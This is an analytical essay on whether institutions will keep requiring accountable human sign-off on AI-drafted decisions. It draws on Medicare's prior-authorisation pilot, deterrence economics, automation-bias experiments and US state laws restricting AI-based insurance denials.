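# Human accountability for decisions made in AI-automated work: whether institutions will require people who answer for them

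## The argument that accountability will keep people in automated work

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do much of the preparatory work behind medical, legal, financial and administrative decisions. They read the file, compare it with the rules and draft an answer. Some predictions about whether people will keep a place in this work are based on what the systems still do badly. The accountability argument is based on responsibility. It holds that institutions will go on requiring a person to answer for each important decision, however good the software becomes, and that this will create lasting demand for people trained to oversee machines.

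For example, a surgeon asks a patient's health insurer to agree in advance to pay for an operation on an arthritic knee. An AI agent, a program that carries out a task of several steps by itself, checks the clinic notes and scans against the coverage rules and drafts a refusal. A doctor on the insurer's staff reads the draft and signs it. The signature is a sign-off, the act by which a named person adopts an output as their own decision.

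Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for older people, has run a scheme much like this since January 2026. In a pilot called WISeR, technology companies review requests for a short list of procedures, including knee arthroscopy, in six states. *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, published by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, says that a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal, while the agency wants approvals to become automatic wherever possible. Jeremy Friese, the head of the contractor Humata Health, described the limit on refusals in Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program’s Lack of Details Worries Critics*: "Under no circumstance ever can our computers say 'no'".

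Suppose the agent's drafts are right 98 times in 100, so the doctor spends most of the day agreeing with them. One reason to keep the doctor is to catch the other two, but that job shrinks as the software improves. The other reason is accountability, which does not obviously shrink. If the refusal was wrong, the patient can find out who made it, and that person has to give reasons and can lose something.

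An agent that is usually right is easier to imagine than it was in 2025. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When researchers introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a best score of 15.8% by mid-2026. Anthropic's product page for a model released in November 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2*, gives 41.3%. Freelance projects are not insurance decisions, and the best agent still fails at more than half of them. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes a trial of six models on real tasks at the research group Epoch AI, where none met the group's standard for an employee. A good deal of work is therefore still protected by what agents cannot yet do, but that is a poor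 basis for planning a training system when the best score on the index rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months.

### Identification, explanation and penalty

A person is accountable for a decision if others can identify them as responsible for it, they have to explain it, and they face a penalty if they decided wrongly. Each of these conditions gives a different reason to keep a person involved.

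Identification matters because an injured party needs somebody to pursue. Freddie Spindler, a law graduate writing in The Open University's *'Sue me, please'*, compares a bad builder with a bad robot builder. The human has a name, an address and a contract. The robot's owner blames a software update from another firm, and the customer has to pursue a claim across three continents. Spindler calls the human advantage the "accountability dividend" and suggests that customers might pay extra for it. Spindler's remedy is a legally responsible person for every job, modelled on the construction industry. But robots could still do the building under that person's name, so identification alone keeps very few people in work.

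In the Medicare pilot, a physician whose request was not approved can seek an explanation by resubmitting it and asking to discuss medical necessity with a peer before the company makes its final decision. Software can also produce reasons on demand, often good ones, but it has no duty to give them and nothing to lose if they turn out to be invented.

That leaves penalty, which matters most. CMS penalises the company for wrong refusals. Its payments are reduced when audits find inaccurate decisions, it can lose its contract if the rate of inaccuracy is high, and it forfeits its fee for a case when the patient wins on appeal. The clinician who signed could, at least in principle, lose their professional licence, but the scheme does not create that risk.

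Medicare's arrangement therefore separates two roles that people often treat as one. A human "in the loop" decides the case before the decision takes effect, while a human "on the hook" faces the consequences afterwards if the decision was wrong. A reviewer with nothing at stake is only in the loop, and an executive whose firm is penalized for a refusal the executive never saw is only on the hook. The argument requires the same person to fill both roles.

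*The Knowledge Horizon* (Phan, 2026), an independent preprint, contains the fullest statement of the argument. It addresses the objection that a company's executives and shareholders already stand behind whatever its software does. Phan replies that this kind of liability works as insurance, compensating people after the harm, and that a firm will pay the fines if they cost less than taking care. Phan cites research by Lund and Sarin on US corporate prosecutions, in which repeat offenders were much larger than other offenders but paid smaller fines relative to their assets. A person who has to approve the action first, and who stands to lose by approving it carelessly, might prevent the harm. This is a reasonable argument for wanting people to approve such actions, but it is weaker as a prediction that institutions will require them, because the same evidence indicates that institutions have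 tolerated the insurance model for a long time.

### The argument in six steps

Laid out in order, the argument runs as follows. The titles in brackets are the later sections that test each step.

1. A consequential decision needs someone whom an institution can penalise if the decision was wrongly made. ("How the prospect of personal loss is meant to produce care"; "Who is penalised when an approved output is wrong")
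2. No institution can penalise an AI system in a way that makes any difference to the system. ("How the prospect of personal loss is meant to produce care")
3. Therefore a human being must sign. ("Laws that require a human to decide"; "Arrangements that do without a human signing each decision")
4. Signing properly takes expertise, because the signer has to be able to tell a sound output from a plausible one. ("How well human reviewers catch machine errors")
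5. Expertise does not appear unaided; somebody has to produce it. ("How apprenticeship pays for itself and what AI does to the bargain"; "Training overseers with AI tutors and simulators")
6. Therefore institutions will pay to produce it. ("How much trained labour a review requirement creates"; "How licensing regimes keep roles filled and trainees practising")

The argument is most open to challenge at the two steps introduced by "therefore". The need for someone to punish leads to a human signature only if punishing the company is not enough, or if the law requires a person anyway. And the need for experts does not ensure that anyone will pay to train them. A hospital may know that it will want skilled reviewers in fifteen years and still plan to hire people trained by another hospital.

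The fourth step also depends on the word "properly". Anyone can sign a form, so an institution that wants only a name on it can easily get one, and the last two steps then do not follow.

### Where the argument comes from

The idea is older than the present technology, but it is hard to establish by how much. A widely shared image shows a slide, supposedly from a 1979 IBM training course, which says that a computer cannot be accountable and so should never make a management decision. According to Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, the image seems to have first appeared online in a Twitter post in February 2017, and the 1979 date rests on the word of the person who posted it. A flood destroyed the original in 2019. IBM's corporate archivist searched several times and could not find the presentation, but this is weak evidence against it because branch offices apparently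 often produced material that nobody archived. The slide may well be genuine, though nobody can now check.

The slide's rule is also stricter than the current argument, which allows a machine to do nearly all the work as long as a person adopts the result. Under the slide's rule the machine may not decide, so Medicare's automatic approvals would not be allowed.

Phan makes the modern, institutional version of the argument, which is that accountability, and not just capability, now limits full automation. Medicine, law, engineering and accounting already license people to exercise judgment in return for submitting to discipline. Phan argues that this exchange cannot work with an AI system, because a fine or a shutdown is no loss to it. AI in a licensed field therefore adds a layer of work beneath the licensed human instead of replacing them. Phan calls the resulting role human orchestration.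 The orchestrator divides up the task, assigns the parts to AI systems, judges the results, spots the cases that do not fit and answers for the whole.

The preprint is itself a small example of the argument's third step. Phan wrote it with heavy AI assistance. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 helped to develop the thesis and draft the text, and models from OpenAI and Google acted as critics. Phan then tried to credit the AI system as a co-author, but authorship rules did not allow it. Journals and professional bodies expect an author to defend the methods, disclose conflicts of interest and retract the work if it is wrong. Phan instead disclosed exactly what the AI systems had contributed and listed one accountable human. In this case, though, signing carried very little burden and no one had to be trained to do it.

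The preprint is mainly reasoning supported by other people's findings. In Phan's preferred method, a person settles disputes between AI agents set up to disagree, and the only trial of it the preprint offers is the writing of the papers themselves. Phan invites lawyers, practitioners and labour economists to test the claims. Phan also leaves open whether human orchestration is permanent, since AI systems might one day have something to lose, legislators might distribute liability differently, or better verification might make unattended systems auditable enough. Phan argues from the absence of any known alternative, but grants that this does not show there is none.

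Rousse and Scapini (2026), a philosopher and an AI practitioner, describe a similar role but reach it through a different argument. In *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, they argue that expertise is turning into orchestration plus answerability: the ability to direct and assess work that one could not have produced oneself, and a readiness to stand behind it. Their main case is "Maya", an accountant at a restaurant chain whose employer gave her three months to build a live revenue-reporting system in software she had never used. ChatGPT wrote the code, which Maya could not have written herself, but her fifteen years of restaurant accounting enabled her to check the output against her own spreadsheets and the company's books. She noticed, for example, when she asked for particular days and received figures for the whole fiscal year.

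Rousse and Scapini's argument relies little on penalties. They treat delivering work as a promise that it will do what the parties agreed, that the person delivering it will help repair it if it fails, and that this person will make amends if the failure was their fault. The argument therefore extends well beyond the licensed professions, since most office work involves promises even though very little of it involves a disciplinary board. It is also weaker, because a customer who prefers a refund guarantee to a promise can choose the guarantee. Rousse and Scapini accept that future systems may handle such relationships convincingly, but they object to handing the relationships over because people would then have nobody to argue with. This is a view about what society ought to keep, and they accept that the orchestrator role may be lasting or transitional, depending on what people choose.

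Neither work supports the sixth step, that the need for someone to blame will fund the next generation of experts, though they are the sources that most resemble this argument. Phan says that human orchestration protects the judgment of today's senior people without producing their successors. Rousse and Scapini call the new expertise "institutionally fragile" because the entry-level jobs where people used to develop judgment are disappearing, and they urge organisations to create protected roles for novices. They would hardly need to urge this if the accountability requirement were going to pay for those roles by itself.

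### Two rival predictions

Someone who doubts the argument can expect one of two things to happen instead.

The first is that institutions will relax the requirement as the systems improve. Reviewing every case takes time and money, and once a system makes fewer mistakes than its reviewer, the review may do harm as well as cause delay. Medicare's plan for automatic approvals is already a step in this direction. CMS also plans to exempt doctors and suppliers from review in the pilot once enough of their requests have met the criteria, and an institution that stops checking a surgeon with a good record could treat a program with a good record the same way. Wrong approvals can hurt patients too, and CMS justifies the whole pilot on the ground that unnecessary procedures injure them. But a wrong approval is much less likely than a wrong denial to produce an appeal, which may explain better than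 the size of the harm why the plan has people review denials and not approvals.

The second prediction is that the requirement will survive as a formality. A signature takes little effort, reassures the public, and gives everyone else in the chain someone to blame. Phan worries about this outcome too, describing a reviewer who scans summaries and ticks boxes as "legally responsible, but functionally disengaged". The Medicare pilot shows why the worry is reasonable. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the contractors can earn a share of the savings when a request does not lead to a paid claim, but lose that fee after a successful appeal. A clinician who overturns draft refusals therefore costs the company money, although the risk of appeals gives the company some reason to avoid bad refusals. Between January and March 2026,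 with the clinician rule in force, CMS wrote to four of the six contractors about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials that it questioned. The letters indicate that CMS did not accept a clinician's review as proof of a sound decision, though they do not establish that clinicians were approving refusals without scrutiny.

Outside observers could tell these futures apart by the share of decisions that carry a person's name and the time that person spends on each. If institutions relax the requirement, the share will fall, as CMS intends for approvals. If they keep it as a formality, every refusal will still carry a name, but clinicians will spend less and less time on each one, until one clinician signs for thousands of patients. Experts will have lasting work only if both the share and the time hold up, and if somebody keeps training new experts.

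## How the prospect of personal loss is meant to produce care

An insurer's doctor reviewing a draft refusal can read the patient's notes or skim the summary, and the signature looks the same either way. According to deterrence theory, the doctor will read the notes if failing to do so could bring a large enough personal loss. Cesare Beccaria, an Italian jurist, and Jeremy Bentham, an English philosopher, developed the theory in the eighteenth century with criminals in mind. Both assumed that people weigh what they might gain from an act against what they might suffer for it. Beccaria argued that a mild but certain punishment restrains people better than a harsh, uncertain one. Bentham advised making punishment heavier where it was less certain. Phan treats professional licensing and malpractice liability as applications of the theory.

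Economists later wrote this down as a calculation. For a reviewer it has four quantities:

- *c* is what care costs the reviewer in time and effort.
- *d* is how far care lowers the chance of a missed error.
- *q* is the chance that a missed error leads to a penalty.
- *S* is what the reviewer loses if it does.

A reviewer who counts only their own costs takes care when *c* < *d* × *q* × *S*.

Suppose, as before, that the agent's drafts are wrong 2 times in 100. A doctor who skims catches none of these errors, and a doctor who reads the file catches three in four. Reading therefore lowers the chance of a missed error by 1.5 percentage points, so *d* is 0.015. Reading a file takes $50 worth of the doctor's time, and a penalty would cost the doctor $200,000, mostly in lost future income. If 5% of missed errors lead to a penalty, reading saves the doctor an average of 0.015 × 0.05 × $200,000,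 or $150 per file, which is more than the $50 of time. If only 1% do, reading saves $30 and the doctor is better off skimming. The doctor breaks even when one missed error in sixty leads to a penalty.

These figures are invented, but with any figures, the duty to answer for a decision produces less care as the software improves, even if the duty stays the same. If the agent improves until only 2 drafts in 1,000 are wrong, *d* falls to 0.0015, and at a 5% chance of punishment reading saves the doctor just $15. The doctor stops reading, although the penalty and the chance of being punished for a missed error have not changed. To restore the incentive, an institution would have to punish more than one missed error in six, or raise the penalty to about $670,000.

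The formula also leaves out an easier way to avoid punishment. If only wrong refusals lead to penalties, a doctor can approve the doubtful cases, which takes less time than reading them.

### When the loss exceeds what a person has

The calculation assumes that the doctor has $200,000 to lose. Lawyers call a person who cannot pay what a court awards "judgment proof". Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. For a doctor in that position, with no other loss to fear, reading the file saves $22.50 at a 5% chance of punishment, and a court cannot increase this by awarding more. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, separate this problem from that of the wrongdoer whom nobody catches, which earlier writers had often treated as one. The distinction matters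 because a heavier penalty can make up for a low chance of detection, as Bentham advised, but only up to the value of what the person owns.

Whether the threat of loss produces care also depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, people pay for the harm they cause however careful they were, while under a negligence rule they pay only if they took too little care. For a doctor with $60,000 to lose and a 5% chance of punishment, reading the file saves only $45 under strict liability, because a careful reader still misses one error in four and sometimes pays for it. Under a negligence rule, a careful reader pays nothing, so reading saves the full $60, more than the $50 it costs. Shavell showed that, in general, a negligence rule induces proper care at lower levels of wealth than strict liability does. But a negligence rule requires someone to establish whether the doctor read the file,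 and a signature is no evidence of that.

Shavell found that insured people take the right amount of care if insurers can observe how carefully they work and set premiums accordingly. Otherwise, insurance removes part of their reason to be careful. Poorer people also have little reason to buy it. For the person with $30,000, seven-tenths of the premium on a $100,000 policy would cover losses that they would never have borne themselves. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines whether to make people buy insurance or exclude anyone without enough assets. Both remedies can improve behaviour, but they can also prevent people of modest means from doing work that they ought to be doing.

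A professional licence partly solves the problem because it puts future earnings at stake as well as savings. A newly qualified doctor may own almost nothing and still have decades of income to lose. An unlicensed clerk who signed the same refusals could lose a job, but that is a small penalty if similar jobs are easy to find. An institution that wants its penalties to work therefore has some reason to prefer licensed signers, apart from their expertise.

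### What an AI system has to lose

If a fine or a shutdown is no loss to an AI system, as Phan argues, then *S* is always zero. Phan thinks retraining does not change this, because it produces in effect a different system, and the one that made the mistake has not suffered. Phan also doubts that legislators could solve this by making AI systems legal persons. A company can bear liability only because the people behind it can lose money, jobs and reputations. An AI system with a financial bond set aside against its errors would be "merely pre-funded for the damage it causes".

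Phan calls the problem a "compound deficit" because it has two parts. The first is architectural, because current systems have no lasting self and no feelings for a loss to affect. The second comes from training, in which developers reward confident compliance without penalising its wider social effects. Phan compares each part to a pattern in clinical psychology, while insisting that the comparison is not a diagnosis. The first pattern is found in people who know that an act brings punishment but are slow to fear it, and the second in people who grew up in conditions that left them with little regard for social norms. Better training might repair the second part, but nobody has a credible plan for the first.

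One objection is that training already works like punishment, since developers penalise an error and the system changes until the error stops. Phan replies that a doctor who fears a malpractice claim also avoids kinds of negligence they have never come across, whereas an AI system learns only from errors it has made or rehearsed. This is the weakest part of the case, because whether caution carries over into unfamiliar situations is a question for experiment, and Phan argues from the way systems learn without citing a test. A developer can also produce caution without fear by setting an agent to pass unfamiliar cases to a person, though this works only if the agent can recognise them.

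Masley, in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, argues against the whole idea, starting from the supposed IBM slide. Masley accepts that nobody can punish a computer but considers punishment a clumsy way to improve behaviour. Developers can monitor a program all the time, withdraw it as soon as problems appear and alter how it works, while an employer may not do any of these things to a person. Masley's main example is a driverless Waymo car that ran over a cat in San Francisco. Masley roughly estimates that human drivers run over 75 to 150 times as many animals as Waymo cars do over the same distance. Many of those drivers leave before anyone can read their number plates, whereas a driverless car prominently displays its company's brand.

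This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a system must fear punishment before its behaviour can improve. But somebody still needs to have something to lose, because a developer has to want to make the correction. In Masley's example, Waymo has that motive because bad publicity could cost it a lot of money. Correction also depends on someone detecting the error, just as punishment does. People notice a dead cat in the road, but a wrong refusal looks like a right one until the patient challenges it. Masley's comparison with neurosurgery also overstates how precisely engineers can correct AI today. They usually cannot point to the part of a large model that caused an error, so they retrain the model and test whether the fault has gone.

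Masley's reply therefore does not refute Phan's claim that an AI system cannot itself be deterred. But that claim does not establish that a person must approve each decision, because a company that stood to lose enough might monitor and correct its software without such approval.

### Whether a company's liability is enough

Economists who study tort law, the law of compensation for harm, would expect a firm that has to pay for all the harm it causes to buy every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Suppose that a wrong refusal costs the patient $20,000. If the agent is wrong in 2 cases out of 100, and a doctor who reads the files prevents 1.5 of those errors on average, the reading prevents $300 of harm per case (0.015 × $20,000), so the firm pays $50 for it. Once the agent is ten times as reliable, the reading prevents only $30 of harm per case, and the firm stops paying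 for it. On this view, the firm is right both times, and the law doesn't need to require a doctor's review.

Economists have also argued that it makes no difference whether a court penalises the firm or the doctor. A firm that pays the fine can discipline the doctor, and a doctor who risks the fine can demand higher wages. This "equivalence principle" holds only if both can afford the fine.

The economists' conclusion depends on the firm paying for all the harm, and it may well not. If only one wrong refusal in twenty leads to a successful claim, the firm pays an average of $1,000 per wrong refusal. Reading then saves the firm only $15 a case, while the patients would gain $300. To correct this, a court would have to award twenty times the harm. The firm must also have the money. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable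 of causing billions in losses. A small AI contractor that decides claims for a whole state could be in a similar position, and a large one could put the work into a subsidiary with very little capital.

Phan's evidence that fines do not restrain even rich companies comes from Lund and Sarin's *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, which covers US prosecutions of public companies between 2001 and 2018. They matched the prosecutions to 272 parent companies, 51 of which had offended more than once. Repeat offenders paid larger fines on average than the rest ($256 million against $122 million), but their fines were a much smaller share of their assets (0.22% against 16.84%). The bank HSBC paid a record $1.9 billion in 2012 after admitting that it had helped to launder money for drug cartels. It later paid $110 million to settle a case over foreign exchange fraud and $192 million to settle one over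 clients' tax evasion. Prosecutors charged no individuals in either of these later cases.

Lund and Sarin lean toward the view that the fines were too small to work, but they give other possible explanations. A large company has more employees who might break the law, and prosecutors win more attention by pursuing it. Measuring fines against assets can also mislead, because in the deterrence model a $10 million fine outweighs a $5 million gain for any company that can afford to pay it, whatever its size. A fine that is tiny beside a company's assets is too low only if the company's crimes are correspondingly large. Lund and Sarin argue that they usually are, since a bank with 70 million customers can cheat more people than a bank with a few, but they did not measure the harm in each case. *Building Better Compliance*, a response to their article, quotes a review by criminologists who found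 that little is known about how to prevent corporate crime. Carelessness in checking a machine's output is also different from laundering money, even if weak penalties encourage both.

Lund and Sarin's remedy also differs from Phan's. They want prosecutors to pursue guilty individuals, particularly the executives who make the crimes possible, because a fine falls mainly on shareholders who have little power to prevent the next offence. They warn that prosecuting more individuals would, by itself, fall hardest on junior staff. Wells Fargo, for example, fired 5,300 low-level workers after it emerged that employees had opened accounts customers had not authorised. In an insurance company, the equivalent of such an executive is whoever decides how many files a doctor must clear in an hour. Some regimes for senior managers already work on this principle, without requiring a person to sign every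 decision.

So the economists' reply leaves a narrower case for personal penalties than Phan makes. Such penalties, which do not have to fall on the reviewer, add something when a company will not pay for the harm it does, either because few victims make claims or because it has too little money.

### Experiments on answering for a machine's output

Deterrence also works only if people judge better when they have something to lose. Psychologists have tested a milder version of this idea, in which people expect to have to explain themselves to someone.

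*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, shows the problem that accountability would have to solve. Eighty students monitored gauges and a map in a simulated cockpit, and half had an automated aid that prompted them when something needed attention. On 6 of the 100 events, the aid gave no prompt. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students with the aid followed it 3.92 times on average, although they knew the instruments were always right. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The aid was still worth having, since students with it handled about 89 of the 100 events correctly, compared with about 84 for students without it.

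Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) then told participants in a flight simulation that they would have to justify their strategies and results. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) reports that these participants made fewer errors of both kinds and performed better overall. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar benefit among 52 students identifying enemies in a simulated battle. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but the difference disappeared among accountable students. If the students were split evenly across the four combinations of reliability and accountability, each group had only 13.

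The result with professionals was less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated scenarios and made some of them accountable for their performance, with no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, but the researchers noticed this only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may just be more likely to say they feel accountable. Perhaps the experiment could add little to the accountability that airline pilots already have. Licensed reviewers resemble these pilots more than they resemble students, so this finding is more relevant to the accountability argument.

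Few studies have tested accountability in people working with automation. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two and added a third, in which 40 people played a computer game with an automated partner. Wilkins told half to expect an interview and told the other half that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed on three of eleven measures, but not significantly in how ready they felt to justify their decisions. The second group also had an obvious reason not to try hard. Wilkins points out that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last, which matters for jobs where people check files for years.

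Accountability has been studied much more in settings without automation. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed when it improves judgement, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse. Tetlock summarised the conclusion in an interview with Beck (2017): "Most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice." Accountability helps when people expect to answer to an audience they respect and whose views they do not know, and when they are under no pressure to defend something they have already said or done. People who do not know what the audience thinks cannot save themselves effort by agreeing with it, so they have to look for weaknesses in their own reasoning.

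An insurer's doctor may meet few of these conditions. The doctor answers first to an employer that may make money from refusals, and can easily guess which decision the employer prefers. After signing a few hundred refusals, the doctor also has a record to defend. The University of Notre Dame's Mendoza School of Business describes research on Supreme Court justices and managers which suggests that accountability works less well on people who have already indulged a bias, possibly because of pride. If so, an occasional audit would come too late for some reviewers. A disciplinary board whose opinion the doctor cannot predict should do more good than a supervisor with a quota, as long as the doctor has the board in mind while reading the file.

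What people have to answer for may also matter. *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022) combines nine experiments that compared people judged on their results with people judged on how they reached them. It found no significant overall difference in performance (0.09 standard deviations). Judging people on results worked better for complex tasks, by 0.48 standard deviations, and judging them on method worked better for simple ones, by 0.96. That would favour penalising wrong outcomes in difficult cases, but the evidence is weak because the results varied widely between experiments and the listed group sizes do not add up to the stated total of 1,080 participants. These comparisons also don't show whether either kind of accountability is better than none.

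In most of these experiments, the worst participants faced was an awkward conversation. The experiments therefore test the duty to explain much more than the threat of a penalty, and they cannot show whether the risk of losing a licence would make a reviewer more careful or only more anxious to avoid blame.

Working with a machine may also weaken the feeling of responsibility that penalties are supposed to reinforce. Cummings argues that a computer interface can act as a "moral buffer", which lets people feel distant from the harm they do and treat the machine as the one in charge. Cummings bases this largely on analogies with military history and Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which more people refused to give electric shocks when they could see the victim. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* gives more direct evidence from a study of self-driving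 cars, in which people who trusted the car more were less likely to stay alert enough to take over. Most accepted that they were responsible while the car drove itself, but their sense of agency did not significantly affect whether they intended to take back control when something went wrong.

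## Laws that require a human to decide

In some fields, the law already requires a person to decide, whether or not a company's own liability would make it careful. How much human work this creates depends on what the law requires and how easily a company can comply.

Rules of this kind have five parts:

- The trigger is the kind of decision to which the rule applies.
- The qualification determines who may make that decision.
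- The duty of review is what this person has to do before deciding.
- The record shows afterwards who decided, and on what grounds.
- The penalty is what happens if someone breaks the rule, and to whom.

The duty of review matters most for the accountability argument, because a rule without one creates demand only for licensed names.

### California's rule for health insurers

California passed SB 1120 in September 2024. Pluribus News' *New laws curb AI use in health insurance denials* (2025) describes it as the first law of its kind in the United States. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), contains all five parts.

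The rule bars insurers from letting an AI tool refuse, delay or change treatment on the grounds that it is medically unnecessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues, may make that decision. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The insurer must explain a refusal in writing, including the criteria it used and the clinical reasons, and give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. The state regulator may fine the insurer for each failure to comply.

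SB 1120 therefore meets two of the three conditions of accountability. The treating doctor can identify the person responsible and can phone them to ask for reasons. The law does not meet the third condition, because the insurer pays any fines, not the person responsible.

An AI agent may still draft the refusal. SB 1120 regulates the information on which a tool bases "its determination", so legislators evidently expected software to reach some conclusion before the doctor did. The law also sets deadlines of five business days for an ordinary request and 72 hours for an urgent one, but no minimum time that the doctor must spend on either.

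The requirement for a licensed reviewer predates concern about AI. The California Assembly's analysis of SB 1120 lists it as existing law, to which the bill added provisions on software. According to Holland & Knight's *State AI Health Tracker*, an Arkansas law that does not mention AI still prevents insurers from using it alone to refuse a request. This helps the accountability argument, because legislators did not introduce the human reviewer in response to unreliable software, and nothing in SB 1120 releases insurers from the requirement once software becomes more accurate than doctors.

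### How other states vary the rule

Arizona, Connecticut, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas followed California in 2025. RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) lists seven more states for 2026: Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Illinois, Iowa, Utah and Washington. Some of these laws do not take effect until 2027, and Illinois's does not until 2028. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) reports that many insurers had already promised voluntarily in 2025 to have medical professionals review refusals that involve clinical issues. Perhaps they expected the promise to cost little, or hoped it would prevent stricter laws.

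The states all require a person to be involved in refusals, but they differ over what that person must do. In Iowa, AI may do the initial review but may not be the "sole basis" for a refusal, and a qualified reviewer or clinical peer (a clinician with suitable expertise) makes the final decision. A reviewer who reads the AI's summary and agrees with it has arguably met the "sole basis" requirement, because the refusal then also rests on the reviewer's opinion. Georgia requires a review in which a clinical peer "participates", and software may not override that peer's judgement.

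Arizona's law is more demanding. The insurer's medical director must review each refusal individually and exercise independent medical judgement. The director also "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source", as quoted by DHInsights. Utah has adopted a similar rule. Washington follows California in listing what the reviewer must examine, which is easier to check. An investigator can find out whether a doctor opened the patient's history, but can't easily establish whether the doctor judged independently when agreeing with a draft.

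The laws also vary in the qualifications they require of the reviewer. Indiana's law concerns downcoding, in which an insurer pays a claim as though the doctor had provided a cheaper service. Mondaq's *State Legislatures Consider Oversight of Artificial Intelligence in Health Insurance Decisions* describes a requirement that "a human employee or contractor" first review the medical record. RISE Health describes the reviewer as a health care professional. If Mondaq's wording reflects the law, the rule creates work for people who may not have to be experts.

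Several states also require insurers to disclose more about their reviews. National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) compares the rules in Iowa and Washington. An Iowa insurer must attest to the reviewer's qualifications, but only to the treating doctor. A Washington insurer must disclose the reviewer's credentials and specialty to both the doctor and the patient, and must report each year the percentage of its refusals made with the help of AI. That percentage shows how widely insurers use AI, but not how careful the reviewers are. To judge their care, a regulator would need to know how often they rejected the AI's recommendation.

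A larger group of states, at least 25 by April 2026, has instead issued guidance based on a model bulletin from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which state insurance regulators coordinate. The bulletin covers every kind of insurance and relies mainly on written policies, internal controls and inspection by regulators. An insurer can meet most of those expectations with a compliance department, whereas SB 1120 requires a clinician for each refusal.

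### Why the rules cover refusals and not approvals

Nearly all these laws let insurers approve requests automatically. An approval gives the patient and the treating doctor what they asked for, and human review would delay treatment that nobody disputes. Approvals also cost the insurer money, so it has its own reason to check that the treatment is necessary. A refusal saves the insurer money at the patient's expense and overrules a doctor who has examined the patient, so legislators have some reason to want another clinician to take responsibility for a refusal.

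They also have little reason to rely on appeals. Josh Becker, the California senator who wrote SB 1120, pointed out that US insurers denied more than 49 million claims in 2021 and that customers appealed fewer than 0.2% of them, or one in 500, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance*. The doctor in the earlier example had no financial reason to read the file unless at least one missed error in sixty led to a penalty. If penalties followed only from appeals, reaching that rate would require patients to appeal wrong refusals more than eight times as often as refusals in general, and to win every time. A legal duty to review the file beforehand applies whether or not the patient appeals, although someone still has to enforce it.

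The laws have other gaps. KFF notes that most apply to decisions about medical necessity, but not necessarily to refusals made because the plan excludes a type of care. Software may therefore be able to issue these refusals without a clinician, even though the patient is left with the same bill.

The focus on refusals also limits how much work the laws can create, because insurers need reviewers only for the requests they want to refuse. Approvals can be automatic, so an insurer may find it cheaper to approve a doubtful request for an inexpensive treatment than to have a doctor review it.

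### Medicare and the Doctors Not AI Act

Federal rules came before most of the state laws and influenced them. Many older Americans receive their Medicare benefits through private insurers, in a programme called Medicare Advantage. Under regulations issued in 2023 and guidance from 2024, these insurers may not decide medical necessity with an algorithm that ignores the patient's circumstances, and a health professional must review any refusal based on medical necessity. When a private insurer runs coverage under Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, "an individual" with appropriate expertise must make any decision to refuse care. This rule does not address AI, and its drafters may have given little thought to the word "individual", but the word now appears to exclude software.

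Employers' health plans are the largest gap. Most workers with insurance through an employer are in self-funded plans, in which the employer pays medical claims itself and hires an insurer only to administer the plan. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), a 1974 federal law, exempts these plans from most state insurance law, and KFF expects the exemption to cover the new AI rules as well. ERISA does require "full and fair" review of claims, but the Department of Labor has not explained what this means for AI. The department did bring a case, not necessarily involving AI, against a large administrator that allegedly refused claims in bulk without evaluating each one, and the settlement created a fund for patients.

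The Doctors Not AI Act would close much of this gap. Two Democrats and two Republicans introduced it in the House on September 1, 2026, as H.R. 10210. According to FastDemocracy's *HR 10210* (2026), the bill would amend ERISA and two other federal statutes, and cover employers' group plans and individual insurance. The House referred it to three committees and has not voted on it.

*Landsman Introduces Bipartisan Legislation to Keep AI from Making Health Care Decisions* (Office of Rep. Greg Landsman, 2026) sets out the bill's main requirements. AI could help process claims, but a licensed professional with appropriate expertise would have to make any refusal based on medical necessity, after independently reviewing the patient's circumstances. *Doctors Not AI Act of 2026* (Skeete), an AI-generated summary of the bill, adds that reviewers could not presume the AI's output to be valid. The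 insurer would have to disclose the AI's role and the reviewer's credentials in the notice of refusal.

The bill would require a more useful record than most state laws do. Insurers would have to keep the AI's output in the administrative record and make it available to patients, according to *Barrett Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill To Protect Patients From AI Insurance Denials* (Office of Rep. Tom Barrett, 2026). A patient's lawyer could then compare the AI's output with the final decision and see whether the doctor had signed an invented reason unchanged.

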